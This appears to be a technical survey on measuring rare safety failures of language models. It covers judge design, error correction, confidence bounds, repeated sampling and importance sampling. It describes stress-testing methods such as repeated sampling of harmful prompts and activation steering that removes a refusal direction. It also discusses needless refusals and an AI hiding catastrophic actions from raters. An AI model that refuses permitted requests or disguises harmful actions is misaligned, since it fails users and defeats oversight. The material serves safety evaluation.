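Several figures correctly describe the same ten responses. The strict rule gives a failure rate of 30%. The harm score gives 10% with a threshold of 0.75 and 30% with a threshold of 0.5. The average safety score is +0.5.

Averages are the least useful of these for rare failures. Suppose one model always scores +0.9 for safety, while another scores +1 in 95% of its responses and −1 in the other 5%. Both average +0.9, but only the second ever gives a dangerous answer. Wolf and colleagues treat the average as the quantity to increase in their theory, which is reasonable for describing a general tendency. To estimate query risk, a tester still needs to set a threshold and count the responses that fall below it.

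When many responses score just below the threshold for acceptability, a slightly more lenient judge can report a far lower rate of unacceptable outputs. Publishing the full distribution of scores, or the rates at two or three thresholds, lets readers see whether the result is this sensitive.

### Responses that correct themselves

Nazeri and colleagues also require that once a response is harmful, it remains harmful whatever text follows. They borrow the idea from formal methods, the field that proves properties of programs and machines. There, a safety property is one that a system permanently violates once it enters an unsafe state, as when a robot hits an obstacle.

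Because of this requirement, once the judge marks the beginning of a response as harmful, the researchers can count every possible continuation as harmful without generating any of them. They use this to compute lower bounds on query risk.

But a model may correct itself partway through an answer, as in "Yes, you can mix them. Actually, no, that's wrong. Bleach and vinegar give off chlorine gas, so never combine them." Most judges would mark the first sentence as harmful and the complete answer as acceptable. Suppose a model starts with the harmful sentence 1% of the time and corrects itself in 40% of those cases. Counting any harmful beginning gives a query risk of 1%, while grading the complete answer gives 0.6%. If a tester graded complete answers but kept the shortcut, the supposed lower bound would be 1%, which is higher than the true value.

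The assumption therefore holds for some harms but not others. An apology doesn't make working instructions for a weapon less usable, and an agent that deletes a database can't undo the deletion by admitting the mistake. In both cases the harm is complete once the text or action exists. With bad advice, a correction may prevent the harm, at least for a user who reads to the end, but a person listening to a voice assistant in the kitchen might not wait for it.

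A program that searches for banned words automatically satisfies the requirement, because a banned word stays in the text whatever comes after it. Classifiers and human moderators may not satisfy it. Nazeri and colleagues allow all three kinds of judge, so anyone who uses their method with a classifier should check that its verdicts don't reverse as responses get longer.

A tester can enforce the requirement by judging every partial response and flagging the whole response if any part fails. This gives the judge many more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless texts and its errors are independent, about 39% of harmless 500-token responses would get at least one false flag. Errors on overlapping texts are far from independent, so the real figure would be lower, but probably still above 0.1%.

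### Needless refusal

A model that refuses every request has a failure rate of zero under any definition that covers only harm. Such a model is useless, and its refusals are sometimes dangerous, for example when someone who has already mixed bleach and vinegar needs to know to leave the room. The red-line section of OpenAI's 2025 Spec includes a commitment that people should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information in products such as ChatGPT.

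Preaching can also be a violation. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant response starts on the plan, while the non-compliant one tells the user to address the ethical questions first.

Testers can treat needless refusals as a second kind of unwanted output, with its own rate. If the chatbot in the three-prompt example refused 1% of its kettle questions, it would produce 950 needless refusals per 100,000 responses, compared with 124 dangerous answers. Adding the two would give 1,074, most of them refused kettle questions. Reporting the two separately, as Christiano did with catastrophe and reward, is better because a change that reduces one often increases the other.

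Refusals can also affect some users more than others. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) examined a widely used Anthropic dataset for training models to be helpful and harmless. The words "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in prompts from the part about harm, while "old", "American" and "young" were more common in the part about helpfulness. The researchers trained three older models on versions of the dataset and found that such training can make models refuse harmless requests, at rates that differ across demographic groups. An overall refusal rate would not show this difference, so it makes sense to compare matched prompts that differ only in the group they mention.

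### Disagreement among raters

For the same dataset, Anthropic's researchers asked crowdworkers to provoke harmful responses from a model and grade them, but deliberately didn't define harm because they wanted varied results. Chehbouni and colleagues found that the crowdworkers understood the task very differently. Some tried to get help with violent crimes, while one asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup. The dataset has no labels for severity, so these attempts count equally.

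The crowdworkers then saw pairs of responses and picked the more harmful one. The other response went into the dataset as the "harmless" choice. Chehbouni and colleagues read a random tenth of these choices, about 4,200 conversations, and sorted them:

| What the "harmless" response did | Share |
|---|---|
| Refused for safety reasons or explained the harm | 11.8% |
| Failed to answer, for example with nonsense or by repeating the question | 44.5% |
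| Gave harmful content that was less bad than the alternative | 43.7% |

Comparing two responses can't establish that either is acceptable. The crowdworkers did what they were asked, but in more than two fifths of cases both responses were harmful. The researchers labeled the conversations themselves, and another group might have labeled them differently. Even so, a tester who treated the preferred responses as examples of acceptable behavior would have a badly wrong standard.

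Written rules should help graders agree. OpenAI reports that its staff could often reach consensus once they had written down the trade-offs precisely enough to make their disagreements concrete. This is the company's account of its own process, and colleagues may agree more easily than strangers.

Some disagreement will remain, and the usual majority vote hides it. Suppose five raters read the ten responses about the cleaning recipe. All five reject the one response that gives the recipe with no warning, and three of the five reject the two responses that say a little is fine outdoors. A majority vote gives a failure rate of 30%. Counting each response by the share of raters who reject it gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 22%. If one of those three raters accepted the two doubtful responses instead, the majority rate would drop to 10% but the average only to 18%. Reporting both figures shows how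 much of a rate depends on contested cases.

### From a definition to a judge

Human raters can't read millions of responses, so most large tests use a language model as the judge. The tester gives the judge the rule, the prompt and the response, and asks for a verdict or a score. In some tests the judge also sees the tested model's private reasoning.

StrongREJECT, the set of harmful requests that Angell and colleagues used, comes with a judge of this kind. The judge scores each response 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A score of 0.75 or above counts as harmful. This threshold suits a test of whether a model gives real help with a harmful request, because a vague or mostly useless answer scores low. It works less well when a partial answer can hurt someone. For example, advice that mixing a little bleach and vinegar is fine outdoors might score 0.5 and count as acceptable.

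Before relying on a judge, the tester compares its verdicts with human verdicts on a sample of responses. This gives the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of unacceptable responses it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of acceptable responses it passes. The false-positive rate is 1 minus the specificity.

These figures are only as accurate as the human labels. Christiano warned that a powerful AI system might take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive to a person. A judge that agreed perfectly with human raters would have a measured sensitivity of 100% and still miss every such action. Christiano suggested that people and AI judge together, as a team more competent than the system being tested.

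### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

With a known sensitivity and specificity, a tester can work back from the share of responses that the judge flags to the share that are really unacceptable. The flagged responses include the unacceptable ones that the judge catches and the acceptable ones that it flags by mistake:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

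Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It can make an enormous difference when failures are rare. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 10 per 100,000, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which would be an excellent judge. In 100,000 responses, the expected numbers are:

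| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Acceptable | 100 | 99,890 | 99,990 |
| Total | 109 | 99,891 | 100,000 |

The judge flags 109 responses, about eleven times the true number of failures, and roughly 92% of the flags are false. The correction recovers the true failure rate of (0.00109 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.0001, or 10 per 100,000.

The correction needs a very precise value for the false-positive rate. A tester who believed it was 0.09% instead of 0.1% would get a corrected rate of 21 per 100,000, and one who believed it was 0.11% would get −1 per 100,000, which is impossible. A tester would need human labels for about 384,000 acceptable responses to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points with 95% confidence. By comparison, Gupta and colleagues checked their judge against human scores for 40 conversations.

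Chance also affects the result. Even if the error rates were known exactly, the number of flags in 100,000 responses would typically vary by about 10 from one sample to the next. That is as large as the number of real failures, so the corrected rate could easily come out at zero or at twice the true value. A larger sample reduces this variation but does not correct an error in the estimated false-positive rate.

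Having people review the flagged responses is usually more practical, since reading 109 of them takes only an afternoon. If the reviewers correctly identify the 9 real failures, dividing 9 by the judge's sensitivity gives an estimate of 10. The review removes false positives without anyone having to know their rate, but the tester still needs the sensitivity to account for missed failures. Sensitivity is hard to measure when failures are rare, because a random sample of unflagged responses will contain almost none. Testers therefore often measure it on failures they have deliberately provoked, which a judge may recognize more easily than natural ones.

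A judge's error rates can also differ from prompt to prompt. For example, a judge might almost never misread an answer about kettles but often misread fiction about a poisoning. If a tester samples 10,000 responses to a prompt that the judge often misreads, the same mistake will recur many times and look like a real pattern. Testers can catch this quickly by reviewing a few flagged responses for every prompt.

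### Guarantees for judges

Comparing a judge with human labels gives an estimate of its error, and researchers have begun to look for guarantees. In November 2026, Lamb and colleagues published upper limits on how often a safety judge is wrong. The limits hold with 95% confidence for new responses from the same source. They come from PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), which relates a model's error on examples it has seen to its error on new ones.

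A tester normally can't trust a judge's error on its own training examples, because the judge may have memorized them. The theory accounts for this by adding a penalty for complexity. A judge with a short description can memorize very little, so its training error is a good guide to its error on new examples. Lamb and colleagues train a very small update to an existing guardrail model, then compress the update and count its length in bits. For one model with eight billion parameters, they reduced the smallest version of the update from 576 bits to 80 by storing one scaling factor for the whole model instead of one for each layer.

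Let e be the judge's error on n labeled examples, and let K be the length of the update in bits, plus a small overhead, times ln 2. For 95% confidence, the guaranteed limit E is the largest value that satisfies

e × ln(e/E) + (1 − e) × ln((1 − e)/(1 − E)) ≤ (K + ln((2 + √(2n)) / 0.05)) / n

The left side measures how far E is from e. The right side shrinks as n grows and increases as the update gets longer. With an 80-bit update and an error of 10% on the examples, the guaranteed limit would be about 27% for the smallest of the study's four datasets (792 examples) and about 10.7% for the largest (300,567 examples).

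The real limits were weaker because the judges made more errors. On BeaverTails, the largest dataset, the best limits for the five guardrail models ranged from 16.9% to 22.6%. With so many examples, the penalty for complexity adds only a percentage point or two, so most of each limit comes from the models disagreeing with the labels. Some of that disagreement may be the raters' fault. The theory also assumes that each response has one correct label, which contested cases don't fit. LoRA, a common but less compact way of updating the models, had a limit of 100% on every dataset, so it gave no useful guarantee.

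Lamb and colleagues also give limits for the Brier score, the average squared difference between the judge's stated probability and the correct label of 0 or 1. These limits are useful to anyone who sets a threshold on those probabilities, because a judge can be right most of the time and still be badly overconfident.

An overall error limit of 16.9% is far too loose for measuring rare failures. The true failure rate can differ from the flagged rate by as much as the judge's total error, which under this guarantee could be as high as 16,900 per 100,000. The limit also combines misses with false alarms, which must be measured separately to correct for judge error. At present, these guarantees are more useful for choosing between judges, or for checking that a judge has learned a new set of rules from a few hundred examples.

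A guarantee also applies only to the conditions under which the tester collected the examples. Lamb and colleagues require the model under test, its sampling settings, its system prompt and the mix of prompts to stay the same. A developer who releases a new version of the model has to certify the judge again with labeled responses from that version.

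## Measuring the failure rate on one prompt by repeated sampling

Once a tester has a judge, the simplest way to estimate a prompt's query risk is to send the prompt many times and count the failures. The tester fixes the prompt, the system prompt and the sampling settings, chooses a number of responses n, and draws each response in a fresh conversation. If the judge finds x of the n responses unacceptable, the estimated query risk is x/n. The tester should report this estimate with a confidence bound, since x/n can be far off when failures are rare.

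Each response has to come from a new conversation because the usual formulas treat the responses as independent draws. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* that when a user regenerates an answer in ChatGPT, the new answer may depend on the earlier ones.

### What a single greedy answer misses

Many tests skip the repetition and grade one greedy answer per prompt. Each prompt then scores either 0 or 1, whatever its query risk.

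Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce random noise in a test. In Miller's example, a model's chances of answering correctly on a true/false test range evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Greedy decoding (temperature 0) rounds each chance to 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions. If the chances instead range evenly from 1/3 to 1, the rounding also raises the average score from 67% to 75%. In a safety test, the most likely answer to a harmful request is usually a refusal, so the same rounding makes a model look safer than it is.

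The full results of the 313-request experiment by Angell and colleagues give an idea of the size of this effect. The figures are the shares of requests that drew at least one harmful response:

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

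Repeated sampling also changed the safety ranking of only one pair of models. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request it failed on more. The greedy test ranked the other models correctly, but its failure rates were far off.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Leak@k* for unlearning, which is training meant to remove chosen information from a model. The supposedly forgotten information appeared more often as they drew more answers, but the ranking of the unlearning methods hardly changed. A greedy score is therefore more useful for roughly comparing methods than for estimating risk.

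### Why more samples find more failing prompts

If a prompt has query risk r, the chance of at least one failure in k responses is 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ. For a test set of N prompts with query risks r₁ to r_N, the expected share that fail at least once is the average:

S(k) = (1/N) × Σ [1 − (1 − rᵢ)ᵏ]

This share can only rise with k, and how quickly it rises depends on how the risk is spread over the prompts. Suppose two models each face 100 prompts. Model A has a query risk of 0.5 on two of them and zero on the rest, while Model B has a query risk of 0.001 on all of them.

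| Samples per prompt | Model A: prompts with a failure | Model B: prompts with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 2.0% | 63.2% |
| 10,000 | 2.0% | almost 100% |

Model B fails a tenth as often as Model A, so it is safer for people who ask each question once. But someone who keeps asking can eventually get a harmful answer from it on any of the 100 prompts. S(k) measures how exposed a model is to repeated asking, so it shouldn't be read as a failure rate.

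Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, found that the two measures diverged in real models. They sent each of 5,694 prompts from AIR-Bench, a set of risky requests, to two models five times, then 150 times in a separate run.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, 5 samples per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Failure rate, 150 samples per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
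| Prompts with a failure, 5 samples | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure, 150 samples | 1,554 | 290 |

Taking thirty times as many samples left the average failure rate almost unchanged but at least doubled the number of prompts flagged as failing. Some of the extra prompts are probably false positives, because the judge agreed with a human grader on only 80% of 200 responses.

A tester who has already drawn n responses to a prompt can estimate the chance of a failure in any smaller number k without drawing more. If c of the n responses are failures, Reisizadeh and colleagues use

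1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This averages over every possible batch of k responses. With 2 failures in 200 responses, the estimated chance of at least one failure in 50 is 43.8%. Putting the estimate 2/200 into 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ gives 39.5%, and this simpler method is too low on average.

### Power laws in repeated attempts

If a prompt has query risk r, the chance of seeing no failure in k attempts is (1 − r)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. With a query risk of 0.5, that chance is less than 1 in 1,000 after 10 attempts. The average over many prompts often shrinks much more slowly. If query risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average is 1/(k + 1), so about 1 prompt in 11 has produced no failure after 10 attempts, and about 1 in 101 after 100. This average nearly follows a power law, which means that it falls almost in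 proportion to a fixed power of k.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied this in data from repeated attempts to get past several models' safety training with 159 harmful prompts. Each prompt followed the exponential rule, but for most models the overall curve followed a power law. The researchers measured the negative logarithm of the average success rate. Once most prompts have failed, this is close to the share that have not. They proved that it falls as k⁻ᵇ only if the density of query risks near zero behaves like rᵇ⁻¹. A power law therefore requires enough prompts with very small but nonzero risks, which keep producing first failures long after the riskier prompts have failed.

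Llama 3 8B was an exception. Its curve fell faster than any power law because the attacks succeeded on every prompt within the sampling budget, which left no group of very resistant prompts to slow the decline.

This suggests a way to predict the curve from fewer samples by fitting a distribution to the query risks and calculating S(k) from it. On artificial data, Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the exponent b with about a tenth of the error of the usual method, which fits a straight line to the curve on logarithmic axes. But a prompt with a risk well below 1/n will probably produce no failures in n samples, so the shape of the distribution has to be assumed at these low risks, which matter most at large k.

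### How much risk a clean test rules out

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 responses to one prompt and finds no failures. If the query risk is r, the chance of this result is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% at r = 0.003, so any higher risk would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The tester can report with 95% confidence that the query risk is at most about 0.3%.

For n clean responses and an accepted chance of error α, the upper limit u solves (1 − u)ⁿ = α, which gives

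u = 1 − α^(1/n)

At 95% confidence this is close to 3/n:

| Clean responses | 95% upper limit on the query risk |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

To claim that a query risk is below one in a million, a tester therefore needs about three million responses to that one prompt without a failure. If one response fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million in total. Few testers can collect that many responses for more than a handful of prompts, so researchers have developed alternatives such as importance sampling.

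The same reasoning covers tests with failures. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1934, is the query risk at which x or fewer failures would occur with probability α:

Σ C(n, j) × uʲ × (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ʲ = α, summing over j from 0 to x

A matching equation for x or more failures gives a lower limit. A tester who wants both limits assigns half of α to each. Nazeri and colleagues do this even when there are no failures, so their 95% upper limit for 1,000 responses without a failure would be 0.37%, rather than the one-sided 0.30%. Anyone publishing a limit should state which convention they used.

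For 10 failures in 10,000 responses, the two-sided 95% interval runs from 0.048% to 0.184%, so even with ten failures the upper limit is nearly four times the lower one. A footnote by Angell and colleagues uses this example but misprints the upper limit as 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, which is lower than the estimate of 10⁻³.

A common shortcut calculates a 95% confidence interval as the observed failure rate p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) and n is the number of responses. With no failures, p is 0 and the interval has zero width, as if the tester had proved that the model never fails. *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025) argues against such intervals for small tests. For rare failures, even a few hundred responses are not enough, because the interval has zero width after 1,000 responses without a failure,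 just as it does after ten.

The Clopper–Pearson limits apply to the rate at which the judge flags outputs, so the tester still has to correct for the judge's sensitivity. If the judge flags 90% of unacceptable outputs, the correction raises an upper limit from 0.30% to 0.33%.

### Why the interval jumps

Nazeri and colleagues tested one prompt at two temperatures and plotted the 99% interval as the number of samples grew. At a temperature of 0.7, there were no harmful responses and the lower limit stayed at zero. At 1.0, the limits jumped when failures appeared.

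After 999 clean responses, the 99% interval runs from 0 to 0.53%. If the next response is a failure, the upper limit jumps to 0.74% and the lower limit rises to 0.0005%. It then takes about 400 more clean responses to bring the upper limit back down to 0.53%. One failure has a larger effect than one clean response because it is strong evidence against a very low risk, whereas a clean response is only weak evidence of a low one.

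Because the limit jumps, testers are tempted to stop sampling when it is low. The stated confidence holds only if they choose the number of responses in advance. A tester who watches the limit and stops as soon as it looks low enough will be wrong more than 1% of the time.

Testing many prompts creates a similar problem. If a tester computes a separate 95% upper limit for each of 313 prompts, they could expect up to about 16 of the limits to fall below the true failure rate. To have 95% confidence that all 313 limits are correct, the tester can divide α (here 0.05) by 313. The limit for a prompt with no failures in 10,000 responses then rises from 0.030% to 0.087%.

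Some developers may care more about how soon the first failure will come than about the query risk. With independent responses and a query risk of 0.001, the first failure takes 1,000 responses on average, but it has a 50% chance of coming within 693 and a 5% chance of coming within 51. Davidov and colleagues predict a lower limit on the number of responses until the first failure for new prompts from the same source as the tested ones. Their guarantee holds even if the responses to a prompt depend on each other, but it requires the tester to set the number of samples for each prompt before seeing any of the responses.

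### Bounds for graded scores

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) proposes four bounds that work for any model and any judge. For yes/no verdicts, it uses the one-sided Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the failure rate. With the paper's usual 1,024 responses and 99% confidence, the lowest possible limit, reached when no response fails, is 0.45%.

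For scores between 0 and 1, their general bound limits the chance of exceeding any threshold. Let F(s) be the share of sampled responses that score s or less. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality guarantees, with probability at least 1 − α, that for every threshold s at once

P(score > s) ≤ 1 − F(s) + ε, where ε = √(ln(1/α) / (2n))

Suppose that, of 1,000 responses in the cleaning-recipe example, 700 have a harm score of 0, 200 score 0.5 and 100 score 1. At 95% confidence, ε is 0.039, so the chance of a score above 0 is at most 33.9% and the chance of a score above 0.5 is at most 13.9%. A Clopper–Pearson limit for scores above 0.5 would be tighter, at about 11.7%, but the tester would have to choose the threshold before seeing the scores, whereas the DKW bound allows the tester to choose it afterwards.

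This freedom requires many more samples when failures are rare. After 1,000 clean responses, the DKW bound is still 3.9%, compared with 0.3% for Clopper–Pearson. Reaching a bound of 0.1% would take about 1.5 million clean responses with DKW, compared with 3,000 with Clopper–Pearson. A tester who cares about only one threshold should fix it in advance and treat each score as a yes/no verdict.

The third bound limits the average score. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into small intervals and adds up the highest values that the DKW inequality allows. With narrow intervals, the result is close to the sample average plus or minus ε, where ε is now √(ln(2/α) / (2n)) because there are two limits. In the example, the sample average is 0.20 and the limits are 0.157 and 0.243.

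The fourth bound limits the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around their average. It uses the largest possible squared distance from the average within each interval. Spread matters because an average can hide occasional very bad responses.

For quick checks during development, Scholten and colleagues add twice the sample standard deviation to the sample average, though the result comes with no guarantee. In the example this gives 0.86, compared with 0.20 for a model that always scores 0.2. But this measure is poor at detecting very rare failures, since a model that scores 1 once in 10,000 responses and 0 otherwise gets only 0.02.

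### What greedy tests of unlearning and alignment missed

Scholten and colleagues applied these bounds to a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. They counted an answer as a leak if it contained the keyword for the question. With greedy decoding, the model seemed to have forgotten everything. With sampling, the upper limit on the chance of a leak was above 10% for 38% of the questions. At their usual settings, a limit above 10% requires about 80 leaks in 1,024 answers, so the high limits come from many leaks rather than a wide safety margin around a few.

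They also tested methods for making a small model forget facts about invented authors. Some pairs of methods had identical greedy scores on a question, but the scores of their sampled answers had very different spreads. For two of the methods, the greedy score was close to the sampled average, and only the large standard deviation showed that some answers still leaked many of the facts.

Some leaks in such tests are guesses rather than memories, though. Reisizadeh and colleagues used a question about which bus route will replace route 666 to Hel in Poland. The answer is 669. Their comparison model, retrained without the relevant news, also produced 669 in the worst of its 64 answers. With enough attempts, a model can guess a number that close to 666. People testing unlearning therefore need to sample a model that was not trained on the information, and count only the leakage above that model's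 level.

To test alignment, Scholten and colleagues drew 1,024 responses to each of 100 harmful requests from three small models (Phi-1.5, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B). The models generally looked robust when judged by their greedy answers, but the sampled answers showed that none of them was. These models are old, so we can infer little about current ones from the exact rates. They were also sampled with top-p at 0.9, and full sampling might have revealed more kinds of failure.

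### More prompts or more samples per prompt

A tester who can afford 10,000 responses could draw them all for one prompt, draw one for each of 10,000 prompts, or do something in between. To estimate the failure rate R, the tester draws N prompts from the input distribution and K responses to each. The variance of the estimate is

(B + W/K) / N

where B is the variance of the query risk between prompts and W is the average of r(1 − r), the variance of single verdicts on the same prompt. With a fixed total T = N × K, this becomes (K × B + W) / T, which is smallest when K is 1. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for a different average, and notes that it assumes a free supply of new prompts.

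Ignoring the grouping of responses by prompt can make a result look far too precise. Suppose the 100 prompts given to Model A are a random sample from its traffic, and the tester draws 100 responses to each and measures a failure rate of about 1%. If the tester treats the 10,000 responses as independent, the calculated standard error is 0.10 percentage points. The correct standard error is 0.70 points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from which prompts were sampled. These 10,000 responses estimate the failure rate about as precisely as single responses to 200 different prompts would.

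The remedy is to calculate one average per prompt, r̂ᵢ, and use the spread of those averages around the overall rate R̂:

standard error = √( Σ (r̂ᵢ − R̂)² / (N × (N − 1)) )

Prompts can also come in groups, such as rewordings of one request or several questions about the same text. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within each group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. Confidence intervals built from clustered standard errors still rely on the normal approximation, though. In the Model A example, 1% plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a lower limit below zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* tries a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate, which varies around an overall rate.

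Extra samples per prompt become worthwhile when prompts run out. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that spending the budget on new questions, each asked once, stopped reducing the error when every question had been asked. More samples per prompt help only until W/K, the variance left from sampling within prompts, is small compared with B, the variance between prompts. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, two samples per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of samples can cut it by more than two thirds.

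Repeated samples also help in comparing two models on the same prompts. Similar models tend to find the same prompts hard, so comparing their results prompt by prompt cancels much of the variation between prompts. Most of the remaining noise comes from randomness in individual answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found this pattern across many tests of ability. On a set of 164 programming problems, with one answer per problem and no pairing of results, two models had to differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing the results by problem and averaging several answers to each reduced this to 2 to 4 points.

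One sample per prompt is far too few to find risky prompts, and 10,000 per prompt is usually too expensive. As a compromise, Broadwater and Broadwater drew five responses to every prompt, trained a program on the results to predict which clean prompts were most likely to fail later, and checked its ranking against the 150-sample run. The top tenth of the ranking contained 25.4% of the prompts with hidden failures for Qwen and 18.7% for Gemma, compared with 10% for a random choice. Ranking prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed worked almost as well.

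This usefully reduces the work, but about three quarters or more of the hidden failures were outside the top tenth, so a low rank is no evidence that a prompt is safe. Choosing prompts this way also makes the sample unrepresentative, so a tester who also wants a failure rate should estimate it from the first five responses, before the selection. Methods that choose the next prompt as results come in can also leave some prompts untested. In a test on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, the adaptive method in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) had tried only 26% of the prompts after collecting as many responses as there were prompts. Its estimate for the rest relied entirely on its starting assumptions.

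## Estimating failures too rare for ordinary sampling

When failures are rare, repeated sampling produces nearly all acceptable responses. Researchers address this in three main ways. They sample from a second model that fails more often and correct for the difference, push the original model's own sampling toward failures, or search the tree of possible responses for harmful branches and add up their probabilities.

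All three take the prompt as fixed, so the formulas below omit it. In them, p(y) is the probability that the tested model (the target) gives response y, and h(y) is the judge's verdict on that response. Estimating the risk from rare prompts is a separate problem.

### Importance sampling

Suppose the tester has a second model, called the proposal, that gives response y with probability q(y). Multiplying and dividing each term of the query risk r by q(y) leaves the sum unchanged:

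r = Σ p(y) × h(y) = Σ q(y) × [p(y) / q(y)] × h(y)

The right-hand side is an average over responses from the proposal. The tester can therefore draw k responses from the proposal, have the judge label them, and calculate

r̂ = (1/k) × Σ w(yᵢ) × h(yᵢ), where w(y) = p(y) / q(y)

The weight w(y) corrects for the change of model. If a failure is 5,000 times as likely under the proposal as under the original model, it counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions equals the true query risk.

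This works only if the proposal can produce every failure that the target can, so q(y) must be above zero wherever p(y) × h(y) is. Angell and colleagues state a stricter condition, that the proposal must be able to produce everything the target can. A failure that the proposal can't produce never appears in the sample, so the estimate leaves out its share of the risk. Language models normally give every token some probability, so in theory they meet the condition. Top-p sampling sets many of those probabilities to zero, which breaks the condition, so the tester should turn it off for the proposal.

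### A worked example

Suppose the true query risk is one in 10,000, and the proposal fails half the time because it makes every failure more likely by the same factor, 5,000. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. Of 500 samples, about 250 are failures, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the true risk. Its standard error is about 4.5% of the true value. Ordinary sampling would need about five million responses to match that precision.

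Real proposals don't make all failures more likely by the same factor. In the bleach and vinegar example, a model might fail bluntly ("Yes, sure") or after some hedging ("Well, yes"). Suppose the target mostly fails by hedging, but the proposal mostly fails bluntly:

| Kind of failure | Probability in the target | Probability in the proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.00001 | 0.499 | 0.00002 |
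| Hedged | 0.00009 | 0.001 | 0.09 |

The proposal still fails half the time and the true risk is still one in 10,000. But 500 samples have a 61% chance of containing no hedged failures, and the estimate is then about 0.00001, ten times too low. A single hedged failure adds 0.09 / 500 = 0.00018, raising the estimate to 0.00019, almost twice the true value. The estimates are correct on average, but most are far too low. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage.

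A common check is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each failure in the sample. It equals the number of failures if their weights are equal, and falls toward 1 if one weight dominates. With one hedged failure among about 250 blunt ones, it is 1.1, which is a clear warning. With no hedged failures, it is about 250, which looks excellent even though the estimate is then ten times too low, because the check can't detect a kind of failure that never appeared in the sample.

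The judge's mistakes also matter more than they do in ordinary sampling. A typical refusal has a weight of about 2, because the target almost always refuses and the proposal refuses half the time. Wrongly flagging one such refusal among the 500 responses adds 2 / 500 = 0.004 to the estimate, 40 times the true risk. Testers should therefore read the flagged responses with the largest weights, since each could be a false alarm or the only example of an important kind of failure.

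### Building the proposal

The best possible proposal is the target restricted to its failures, q(y) = p(y) × h(y) / r. Every weight would then equal r, so a single sample would give r exactly. Building this proposal requires already knowing r and being able to find all the failures, so researchers instead look for a model that fails often but in much the same ways as the target.

Angell and colleagues create a proposal distribution by activation steering, which shifts the model's internal state (a long list of numbers) along a chosen direction as it writes. For harmful requests, they partly remove a direction associated with refusing. Increasing λ, the strength of the shift, produces more failures but also moves the proposal further from the target and makes the weights more uneven.

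Uneven weights are a particular problem for long responses because a response's weight is the product of its tokens' ratios. If one failure's ratio is 5% higher than another's at every token, its weight is about 130 times as large after 100 tokens. Angell and colleagues use two techniques to keep the proposal closer to the target.

The first is mixing. At each step, the proposal's token probabilities become a weighted average of the two models' probabilities:

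q_mix(token) = (1 − α) × q(token) + α × p(token)

This mixture guarantees that the proposal can produce anything the target can, and it limits the ratio p/q_mix for any one token to 1/α, or 2 if α is one half. Over a long response, the product of these ratios can still be very large. A tester could instead choose one of the two models at random for each whole response and calculate the response's weight from the combined probability, which would limit that weight to 1/α. With α at one half, the tester would never need more than about twice as many samples as with ordinary sampling.

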